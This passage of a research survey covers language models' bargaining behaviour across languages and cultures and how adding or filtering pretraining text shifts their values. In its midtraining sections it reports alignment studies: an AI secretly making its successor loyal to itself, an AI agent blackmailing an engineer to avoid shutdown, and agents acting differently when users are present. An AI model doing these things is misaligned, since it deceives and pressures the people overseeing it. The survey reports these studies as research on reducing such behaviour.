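| Tsimané | 25% | 60% or 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |

González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble the people. They point out that the simulated Hadza refused low offers more often than the simulated Tsimané and Machiguenga, as the real Hadza did. The full table gives less reason for confidence. The rank correlation between the two refusal columns is only about 0.2, and the simulated Aché refused nearly three quarters of low offers although the real Aché refused none. (The columns are not exactly comparable, since the field figures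 cover all the offers that people actually made.)

GPT-3.5 approved offers of about 60% most often under all five cultural profiles, and also with no profile. The model's default seems to have persisted despite the description of the culture. These results also count against simple recall. A model that had memorized the famous finding about the Machiguenga would have approved low offers most often under their profile, but GPT-3.5 approved offers of about 15% far less often than offers of 60%.

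The simulated dictators resembled real people even less. Real Tsimané and Orma dictators most often gave half. The simulated Tsimané approved giving half in only 3 of 100 trials and giving nothing in 21, while for the simulated Orma the counts were 4 and 11. The agents were asked whether they agreed to give "at most" a certain amount. This unusual wording may have confused them, since they rejected nearly every proposed gift, whatever its size.

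A stronger model might do better, although González Bonorino and colleagues report comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But a stronger model cannot fix the profiles' reliance on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, where most of them came from. The agents were therefore acting out an outsider's account. One simulated Hadza responder rejected $6 out of $10 because taking more than the proposer would violate the group's egalitarian values. That reasoning follows from a description of the Hadza as egalitarian, but real responders who refused offers of more than half were mainly Au and Gnau.

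### Models from different countries

If models absorb norms from the text of the country where they were made, Chinese and American models should bargain differently even in the same language. Sun and Wang tested four models from each country and found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the four experiments.

Comparisons of models in money games are less systematic. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a striking contrast between the two companies' models in trust games, but the researchers tested them only in English. In Polachek and colleagues' study, the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 both made very low offers in the ultimatum game, but so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two Chinese models gave very different amounts in the dictator game.

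The buyers in Liang and Xu's tournament did much better with Alibaba's Qwen models than with OpenAI's or Google's. This difference could come from the companies rather than their countries, since each company has its own training data, reward models and instructions to raters. To attribute it to country, a researcher would have to compare several companies from each country and show that their models differ more between countries than within them.

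### Other explanations for a language effect

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) examines how language models play repeated games in several languages. In Arabic, and to a lesser extent Vietnamese, models were especially likely to follow a strategy of never cooperating. The ranking of languages was similar for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, and the paper suggests that it may reflect cultural priors in the training data.

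Text in one language can shift a model's answers in that language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data, along with evidence that it influences what models write about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Researchers can search for state media because its publishers are known and it repeats known phrases. Nobody has traced a bargaining habit to text in this way, and several other causes would produce the same kind of result.

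Models are still worse in most languages than in English, and a model that loses track of the rules or its own limit will bargain differently for reasons unrelated to norms. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on dialogue games in 30 languages. The median language scored 10% below English, and the median model scored 42% lower in Irish than in English. In Sinha and colleagues' study, opening offers varied more in all three Indian languages than in English, as one would expect if the models were less certain what to do. Shared weaknesses in Arabic and Vietnamese could also explain why the languages ranked in the same order across four models.

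Poor skill is a less obvious explanation for the Korean results, because the buyers opened at nearly the same price in both languages, but it is still possible. In Sinha and colleagues' price game, the least capable seller also conceded the most, so a seller that concedes more in Korean may just be worse at selling in Korean.

Translating a prompt can slightly change its meaning. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* examined how models rate humans and AI systems in English and Chinese. The models rated humans as more perceptive about emotions in English but not in Chinese, where the phrase was closer to "considerate of others". Productivity ratings also differed between humans and AI systems only in English, and the Chinese word stressed efficiency. Intrinsic worth had equivalent wording in both languages but still showed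 a smaller language effect, so translation did not account for all the differences.

Eom and Khandwekar caught a similar problem before running their study. Their translation program had added friendly closing lines, such as an invitation to message the seller, to four of the twelve advertisements. These lines would have made only the Korean advertisements warmer, so the researchers removed them.

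A model given a Korean prompt may work out its answer mostly with concepts it learned from English text, then express the result in Korean. What looks like a Korean norm could then be an English-language description of Koreans, triggered by the Korean prompt. The visible reasoning of some models is consistent with this. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that reasoning models spontaneously fall back on English or Chinese in intermediate steps. According to *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), when researchers told a model to think in Spanish about questions in French, 85% of the reasoning was in English. In Sinha and colleagues' games, every model except GPT-4o often gave its reasons in English, whatever language it was bargaining in.

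The language of reasoning can matter more than the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenseless opponent. When the English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate of recommended strikes fell from 93% to 37%. The scenario stayed in English, so a faulty translation cannot explain the drop. When reasoning in Japanese, models also mentioned the "moral cost" and the millions of lives at stake, which were not in the prompt. This looks more like an influence of Japanese text than a loss of skill. However, five of the nine models recommended a strike almost every time in any language.

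**A different mix of texts.** Even if a model did learn its Korean behavior from Korean text, the cause may be the kinds of text available and not the norms in them. In the invented example from the section on next-token prediction, an everyday prompt gave haggling dialogues, advice and game theory weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the probability of an equal split was 0.63. Suppose another language has exactly the same norms in each kind of text but half as much advice online. The weights become about 0.31, 0.54 and 0.15, and the probability falls to

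0.31 × 0.3 + 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.54.

The model would propose fewer equal splits in that language although its speakers value them just as much.

### A test with human bargainers

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying one thing at a time. Eom and Khandwekar propose two of the necessary changes: separating the language of the instructions from that of the conversation, and pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller. Using two languages for each of the instructions, the buyer and the seller gives eight combinations. Testing them with the same twelve advertisements, a neutral buyer, a seller in no hurry and three repetitions would take 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 negotiations, fewer than they have already run.

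*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of computing efficiency, treats the language of the input, the reasoning and the output as three separate settings. Bargaining researchers could do the same, and could also ask for each offer as a bare number so that the wording of the answer doesn't affect the offer.

The explanations predict different results, as the table shows for Korean.

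| Test | Norm learned from Korean text | Weaker skill in Korean | Faulty translation | English descriptions of Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second, independent translation | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect changes | Effect stays |
| English conversation with a Korean persona | Weaker effect | No effect | No effect | Similar effect |
| A game that leaves no room for norms | No effect | Effect remains | Effect may remain | No effect |
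| Comparison with Korean bargainers | Match | Match only by chance | Match if people misread the prompt too | Match if the descriptions are accurate |

For the game without norms, researchers could use the market game that Roth and colleagues used to check that translation did not explain the differences they found between cities. If a model's behavior in this game also changed with the language, the likely reason would be the translation or the model's skill in the language. None of these tests rules out the mix of texts as an explanation. Testing that would require counting the kinds of Korean text in a model's training data.

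The human part of the study should use the same advertisements, targets and translations, with real payments that depend on the price. The basic comparison would be between Koreans bargaining in Korean and Americans bargaining in English. Those groups differ in much more than language, so the study also needs Korean–English bilinguals, each randomly assigned to one language. If the bilinguals bargain the same way in both languages but the two national groups differ, the human difference comes from culture, and a model whose bargaining changes with the language alone is not reproducing what people do.

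The useful measure is how a model's behavior differs between languages. Gemini might make too many deals in both English and Korean and still change by the right amount from one to the other. One correct change would be weak evidence, since a model that shifted at random would move in the same direction as humans half the time. With six language pairs, it would get all six directions right 1 time in 64.

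## What filtering and adding pretraining text has achieved

If a model's bargaining defaults come from human writing, changing that writing in the pretraining data should change them. There seems to be no published experiment that altered pretraining text and then measured offers, acceptance thresholds or concessions. Researchers have altered pretraining text to study other behavior, mainly whether an AI deceives people, seeks power or shows concern for animals. These experiments show how much text it takes to change a model's behavior and how much of that change later training undoes.

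### Three ways to change the text

A developer can remove text, upsample existing text or add synthetic documents. Removal usually relies on a list of banned words or a classifier. It has to happen before the model trains on the text, so filtering the midtraining data doesn't undo what the model learned in pretraining.

Upsampling repeats text that people have already written, so it needs a reasonable supply. The three collections of bargaining dialogues described earlier total roughly 2 million tokens. A developer would have to repeat them about 2,500 times for them to make up 1% of a 500-billion-token training run.

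Synthetic documents avoid this shortage. The developer writes a short description of a norm, and a language model turns it into thousands of articles, reports and stories. The developer can add these during pretraining, midtraining or continued pretraining, which is a short extra run on a finished base model. The later stages cost much less because the developer can reuse one base model for many experiments.

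The effect of removing harmful text also depends on when removal starts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) removed or rephrased harmful text from the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. Starting after 20–60% often made the models most robust, especially against later harmless fine-tuning. But when they also steered the model toward safe text as it wrote, starting at the beginning worked better.

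All the documents added in the experiments below are synthetic, even where a paper calls them "upsampled". These additions therefore show what a developer can teach a model, but are weaker evidence of what models already learn from ordinary human writing.

### Models trained on different accounts of AI

Tice and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For one, the researchers removed text that mentioned AI or described intelligent machines unfavorably. This was 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced it by repeating some of the remaining text. For others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well or badly.

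The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers generated 2,671 of the questions from articles about AI safety and wrote thousands of documents about each of those scenarios. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns cover the article questions after post-training, first with no system prompt and then with one that calls the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

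| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
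| Good conduct added in continued pretraining | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Removing text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and adding examples of good conduct reduced them to 9%. The improvement on the held-out questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But those questions cover similar dangers in the same format, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets.

Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. With no system prompt, the model trained on good conduct throughout still made misaligned choices 22 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one.

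With the system prompt, adding documents only in midtraining achieved about 80% of the reduction that came from adding them throughout, but without the prompt it achieved only about half. Tice and colleagues' conclusion that midtraining alone captures most of the benefit therefore depends on the prompt. In the base models, the late additions had the largest effect, so a researcher who tested only those models would have picked the wrong schedule.

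The models with added text did slightly worse on capability tests. Average scores on seven tests were 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% for the one with good-conduct documents added throughout, and 47% for the two with late additions. Some individual scores fell further. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with documents added throughout scored 55% and the unfiltered one 66%. A full training run cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained each version only once and can't say how much of the difference is due to chance.

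The post-trained Olmo 3 model of about the same size made misaligned choices 15% of the time without a system prompt, almost as rarely as the best model in the table. It had far more ordinary training than these models, so the large gain from synthetic documents may partly reflect how little other training these models had.

### Why adding text worked better than removing it

A simple count shows why adding can be so effective. Suppose text about AIs in difficult situations makes up 0.2% of the corpus, and the AI behaves well in 55% of it. Adding documents equal to 1% of the corpus, all showing good conduct, raises the share of good conduct in such text to

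(0.2 × 0.55 + 1)/(0.2 + 1) = 92.5%.

The added documents outnumber the original ones. Filtering leaves the model with almost no text of this kind, so its answers have to come from what it learned about other characters and situations. On personality tests, the filtered base model's answers were indeed closer to chance than the other models' answers.

The same count badly overstates the effect of bad examples. By that count, adding 1% of bad conduct would make about 91% of such text bad, but misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51%. The rate was 67% when the researchers added the bad examples only in midtraining and 73% when they added them only in continued pretraining. After post-training, the model trained on bad conduct throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. A model's behavior is evidently not proportional to the number of documents that show that behavior.

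Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the bad action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses the other action. A model trained without such text may not recognize the temptation. They suggest that the bad documents could also help, because a model that represents misconduct clearly may be easier to train away from it.

Added text also worked better when it was closer to the test. In midtraining, the researchers tried two sets of stories in place of the targeted documents. One set rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kind AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did, even though the rewritten fiction alone came to about 880 million tokens, more than the targeted documents. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and the decisions in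 these stories were unlike those in the test.

For bargaining, this is an argument against filtering out depictions of greed. A filter that removed every description of a miser or a hard bargain would also remove the passages that explain why people resent them. Such a filter would also be hard to build, because words such as "offer", "share" and "deal" appear in a huge amount of text unrelated to fairness.

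Teaching a model a fairness norm might also take more added text than changing AI conduct did. Suppose 2% of the corpus is about dividing money, and 60% of that text favors an equal split. Adding another 1% that all favors an equal split raises the share only to (2 × 0.6 + 1)/3, or 73%. Much less existing text would compete with documents about how an AI divides money, but those documents might change the model's behavior only when the prompt presents it as an AI.

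### Multiple-choice answers and other behavior

Two-option questions are a weak measure of how a model behaves, because the model doesn't have to detect that a situation calls for a decision, generate the options or carry anything out. The models in this study were too small for more realistic tasks, and Tice and colleagues say their results measure tendencies rather than the ability to act on them.

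OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reused their documents with a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on 230,000 about bad conduct, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

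On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In open conversation, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and the copies trained on them did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made misconduct a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

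Anthropic reports a much better result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. In a test where an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Neither the stories nor the documents were about blackmail, so similarity to the test cannot explain the improvement.

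One likely reason for the difference is that the stories described a character's reasons in detail. A separate experiment with conversations supports this. Training on examples in which the assistant merely avoided the bad action reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed the ethics reduced it to about 3%. The later training also differed between the two studies. OpenAI's was unrelated to safety, whereas Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, which encouraged the same behavior as the documents. They therefore tested whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning under favorable conditions, and found that it did.

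Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Bargaining experiments usually cast the model as a proposer, a seller or a person, so a norm that the model has learned for the assistant character may have less effect in those roles.

### Teaching compassion for animals

Splitting money fairly is a narrower value than not deceiving or overpowering people, and ordinary safety training barely covers it. Compassion for animals is a closer comparison in this respect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. They trained another copy on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gave compassionate answers.

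The researchers then gave both copies 26 open questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. Another language model graded the answers on up to 13 points, including whether they considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

The comparison favors documents for reasons unrelated to their format. The documents were much longer, and the question-and-answer training used only the assistant's replies, so the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens and the copy trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the documents and may have favored answers in their style.

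Kutasov and colleagues made a fairer comparison between documents and conversations by turning each document into a conversation with the same content. Documents were clearly better for teaching a model facts about the constitution, but their advantage was small on open-ended questions about values.

The advantage that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found for documents quickly disappeared. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh nevertheless claim in their list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning. Their experiment started from a model that had already been through post-training, so its "midtraining" came later than the name implies. Tice and colleagues added their documents before any post-training, which may be why more of their effect lasted.

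In a separate experiment on a base model, documents that described compassion as a trait of AI assistants worked better than documents that praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. The animal documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density. Adding a norm about sharing money would therefore probably change other behavior too, and documents on kindness in general might change a model's offers.

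### What survives training for helpfulness or coding

The content of post-training affects how much of a value added by earlier training remains. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026) started with a small Llama base model that had been trained on 3,000 compassion documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarizing text, and another on 5,000 coding examples. All the examples were in English. The table gives the average scores on an updated version of the animal test and on a broader test of moral reasoning.

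| Model | Animal compassion, English | Animal compassion, other languages | Moral reasoning, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| After coding training | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

Helpfulness training reduced the compassion score to about three fifths of its original value, both in English and in the other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew and Vietnamese. Coding training raised the English score slightly, but the increase was not significant. The coding-trained model scored higher than the helpfulness-trained one in every language with at least three questions, though the samples for individual languages were tiny.

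Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes more than coding does because it involves the same kinds of judgment as compassion. Helpfulness training may also teach a model to keep quiet about concerns that the user didn't raise. Both explanations are plausible, but so is general damage to the model. After helpfulness training, the score on control questions about things that clearly cannot suffer fell from 56% to 22%, which a loss of compassion alone would not cause. The study also did not test a third kind of training, such as mathematics, that could show whether coding interferes unusually little or this helpfulness data unusually much.

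Reinforcement learning reduced compassion further, to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. The two versions used different reward models, which could also have caused the gap. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier experiments, reinforcement learning did not reduce compassion, so its effect seems to depend on details that neither paper has identified.

The result for general moral reasoning is less reliable. In one run on 67 English questions, the coding-trained model led by 25.5 percentage points. In another run with the same number of English questions, it led by only 2.8 points, which was not significant. When the researchers included Malay and Hindi, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 52.3% after helpfulness training and 51.2% after coding. They conclude that the compassion effect carries across languages and the general effect does not, but the unstable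 results make the second claim doubtful.

Because its effects spread across languages, English training data could help a model keep a chosen bargaining norm in Korean or Hindi, where good training text is scarcer. It could also displace what the model had learned from Korean or Hindi text about how speakers of those languages divide money.

### A fair rule that costs money

Of these experiments, the closest to a question of fairness is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which invents a world where an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. Under a charter loosely based on egalitarian principles, a voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The alternative rule is to choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing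 AIs that follow one rule or the other.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both rules selected the same crew, so the examples fit either rule. The documents determined how the largest model interpreted these ambiguous examples. In tests where the rules selected different crews, it followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had described the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they had described saving money.

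Replacing just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues also varied how expensive it was to follow the charter. With only ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing the charter's crew as the price rose. After the 2% of conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. In terms of the earlier norm formula, the documents taught the model c\*, what the norm prescribes, and a few contrary examples were enough to lower γ, the weight it gives to falling short of the norm. Asking the model only what is fair would not detect this change.

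A real post-training set could easily contain examples that conflict with a rule of splitting the gain equally. A few hundred conversations in which an assistant helps someone get a used car for less would be an ordinary part of training for helpfulness. The 2% figure comes from a narrow task in which every example was about assigning crews, so it doesn't indicate what share of conflicting examples would matter in a mixed dataset.

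The models also generalized poorly from one part of the charter to another. In a separate test, the fine-tuning examples all favored the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, versus 19% for a model trained without charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing an AI applying them. A developer who wants a model to make fair offers and also refuse unfair ones should probably include documents that show an AI doing both.

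### From choosing an action to naming a price

One experiment, in *Social Priors* (2026), varied the share of documents describing antisocial behavior in a fixed amount of training text, then measured how much money the model sent. It used two sets of documents, one labeled "Antisocial-Intent". When either set made up 1% of the text, the model's endorsement of the world the documents described was 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone.

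The amounts sent did not simply follow these beliefs. When the documents made up 1% of the text, the model sent an average of $4.38 with the first set and $5.41 with the Antisocial-Intent documents, although endorsement was the same. When they made up all of the text, both amounts were less than a dollar lower, at $3.51 and $4.88. This is good evidence that descriptions of how others behave can change what a model does with money. But sending money tests trust or cooperation, so the results do not show what the model would offer if the other side could refuse, or how it would haggle.

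Fine-tuning can also give a model an economic preference of a chosen strength. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments closely matched the targets. However, they trained the model directly to follow a formula instead of adding documents, and investments, unlike negotiating partners, do not react to the model's choices. Their result makes it more plausible that a developer could set a model's a and b in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but it is not evidence that training on articles about fairness would do so.

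The experiments on AI conduct are less direct evidence about how models split money, because they score a choice between two actions and a split is a quantity. A model that prefers "give half" to "give nothing" 91% of the time might offer $50 out of $100, or only $35, when free to name any amount. Both offers are closer to half than to nothing, so the same fall in misaligned choices could accompany quite different offers.

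The right amount also depends on the other side's limit. In the earlier haggling example, where the seller's limit was $60 and the buyer's was $100, an equal split meant a price of $80. If the buyer's limit is $80, it means $70. Documents that repeatedly show an AI settling at $80 could teach a model the number, the habit of stopping halfway between two offers, or the norm of equal gains, and only the last gives the right answer when the limits change. The model would also have to estimate a limit that the buyer is hiding. Adding text about fairness does not teach that skill, so a model that knows the norm could still get the price wrong.

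Changing the pretraining text is more likely to work for a one-shot division with no hidden information, because the norm is easy to state, documents can show it at many different sums, and the model only has to name a share. Tice and colleagues' results make it likely that well-targeted text making up about 1% of the pretraining data would change a small base model's offers. It is much harder to predict how much of that change would remain after post-training, because helpfulness training directly affects how far an assistant gives way to other people.

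## Testing and choosing a bargaining norm to add

Researchers could measure how negotiation text in the training data affects a model's offers by using most of the method from the experiments on AI conduct. They could train the same small model on four versions of the data, give each resulting model the same post-training, and compare how the models bargain.

### Four versions of the training data

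Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for midtraining. One percent of that, or 500 million tokens, would be a reasonable amount of text to add. They added their documents to the usual data, so the models with extra documents also trained slightly longer. It would be cleaner to replace an equal amount of general text with the new text.

| Version | What changes | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
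| Unchanged | Nothing | None |
| Negotiation text filtered out | A classifier removes it, and repeats of other text fill the gap | The filter also removes law, sales and game theory |
| Human negotiation text upsampled | 500 million tokens of real haggling and disputes over money | Repetition, if the supply is small |
| Synthetic documents | 500 million tokens showing a chosen norm | The style and quality of the model that wrote them |

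Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so roughly 680,000 of them would fill the budget. Human text is harder to find. The three collections of bargaining dialogues would fill the budget only if they were repeated about 250 times, and the model would probably memorize them. A classifier could instead find haggling, arguments over money and advice about sharing in the pretraining data. If 0.1% of that data qualified, there would be enough to fill the budget without repetition.

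The filtered version takes the most computing because it needs its own pretraining run, while the other three could all start from one existing pretrained model. A full run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, midtraining accounts for about 1,800 of those hours. Repeating midtraining three times for each of the four versions would show how much the results vary by chance. Together with the filtered pretraining run, this would take about 40,000 hours.

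The first synthetic documents should probably favor splitting by contribution rather than equally. Many models already give exactly half in the dictator game, so there would be little room for equal-split documents to have an effect. A model that moves from 50/50 to 80/20 when one side did 80% of the work has clearly changed. A fifth version could use matching documents that favor an equal split in the same situations. The two sets would share a writer, a format and a length, so a difference between the models would have to come from the norm.

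### What to measure, and what could mislead

Researchers should record offers, acceptance thresholds and concessions in the base models and after each step of post-training. The familiar tests would be the dictator game, the ultimatum game and haggling over a used bicycle. Unfamiliar ones could include siblings dividing an inheritance and an ultimatum game in which the responder gets 40 points for refusing.

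*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) provides another unfamiliar game. Two agents exchange up to five messages each, then buy materials from a shared pool for private projects. If their combined orders exceed the pool, neither earns anything. Each model could find the best joint plan alone, but pairs of models often missed it, partly because they defaulted to equal splits. Such a game can show whether a model has learned to divide the goods or the gains equally.

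The opponent also affects a model's score. When goals conflicted most, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 64% of the best possible total and two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68%, but a mixed pair earned 80%. A model that only bargains with its copy may therefore look worse than it is, so all versions should face the same outside opponents. The user should also be present in all the tests or in none, because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that this changes how agents negotiate.

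Even when every model in a study gets the same post-training, the result can depend on which kind it is. Baines and colleagues taught models a charter for assigning voyages. The charter documents raised rule-following by 34% when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next. In versions with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but then chose the cheapest crew. A bargaining study should therefore try at least two kinds of post-training and check the conversations in both for examples of hard bargaining.

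A null result would also need careful interpretation. Baines and colleagues' smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to the documents even at 50 million tokens, while larger models did. If the human text only doubles what was already in the data, the expected effect is also small, as in the earlier invented example.

Even if upsampling human text affects the model, it may not make it fairer. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) attributes the failures of generative models in bargaining to faithfully copying training data that is far from the Nash solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A model trained on more real haggling might copy the bluffs and broken-off deals along with the compromises.

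### Which norm to write

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) names equity, equality and need as possible principles for a fair outcome. Equity here usually means a split in proportion to contribution. Suppose A and B together gained $100, with A contributing 80% and B 20%. A owes $30 in rent and B owes $70.

| Norm | A gets | B gets | What the model has to know |
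|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $50 | $50 | The size of the gain |
| Split by contribution | $80 | $20 | Who contributed what |
| Split by need | $30 | $70 | Each side's circumstances |
| Halving the disputed part | $65 | $35 | Each side's claim |

The last row is a rule for settling disputes between norms. If A and B are dividing $100, A might claim $80 based on contribution and B might claim $50 based on equality. A's claim leaves $20 for B, and B's claim leaves $50 for A, so only $30 is in dispute. Each gets the amount the other leaves them plus half of that $30, so A gets $65 and B gets $35.

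An equal split requires the least information, but someone still has to decide what to divide equally. Suppose two carpenters share six planks. One can make a table from four planks and sell it for $80, and the other can make a stool from two and sell it for $40. With three planks each, they can make only the stool. If they divide the planks four to two, they earn $120 and can take $60 each.

Splitting by contribution fits how people divide money they have earned, as in the experiments where participants bid for their roles. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on bargaining theory, also suggests that the relative size of contributions should matter for fairness. But people who accept the principle can still disagree about how much each person contributed. If A claims $80 of $100 for doing 80% of the work, but B thinks A did only 60% and claims $40, the claims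 total $120.

Claims of need are the hardest to check, since a stranger can easily invent a rent bill. A norm based on need therefore suits families and flatmates, who know each other's circumstances, better than buyers and sellers.

Halving the disputed part rewards exaggeration. If A claims the whole $100, the rule gives A $75. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes a procedure by Chun that removes this reward by replacing conflicting claims with the largest claim anyone has made. In the example both claims become $80, so A gains nothing by asking for more. Under this procedure and some further assumptions, aiming for an equal outcome is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

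A developer could combine these norms by using equal splits for windfalls, splits by contribution when both sides accept the record of contributions, and a dispute rule for all other cases. As with the charter, the documents would need to demonstrate each part.

### What people expect of a model that bargains for them

Many people seem open to letting AI negotiate for them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) surveyed 1,688 participants who had bargained in groups where some or all players were labeled as AI. Their average willingness to delegate future negotiations to AI was 4.11 on a six-point scale.

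Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider appropriate from a language model acting for someone. Participants rated every way of splitting a sum of 10 in whole units, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the appropriateness of eleven ways to split £10 in a dictator game. The equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model chose it. But people rated eight of the splits less appropriate when a model chose them, including the equal split, which scored about 0.2 lower. The drop in ratings was larger for splits that favored the model's user than for those that favored the recipient.

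In the second, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it is to refuse an ultimatum offer. They found a model's refusal on its user's behalf about as acceptable as a person's. Refusing a low offer was no more acceptable when the offer came from a model than when it came from a person. But refusing an offer of 6 or more out of 10 was more acceptable when it came from a model, apparently because people thought the model was being unfair to its own user.

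These results support an equal split as the default for a windfall and count against the hyper-fair offers that some models make. They also suggest that a model may refuse a bad offer, whereas several current models accept almost anything. The participants were all from two rich Western countries, and none had money at stake in the split. The study also did not cover gains that one side had mostly earned, so it doesn't show whether people would want a model to split the $100 evenly or 80 to 20. Ratings may also differ from behavior. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to refuse high ones.

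### When firm norms prevent a deal

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two developers train bargaining agents separately. One of its games is like two friends choosing between two concerts. They get payoffs of 4 and 1 if both go to the first, 2 each if both go to the second, and nothing if they go separately. The first concert gives the larger total, while the second is better for the worse-off friend. Tossing a coin to pick the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. All three choices treat the friends impartially, so two well-meaning agents can each follow a reasonable principle and end up at different concerts.

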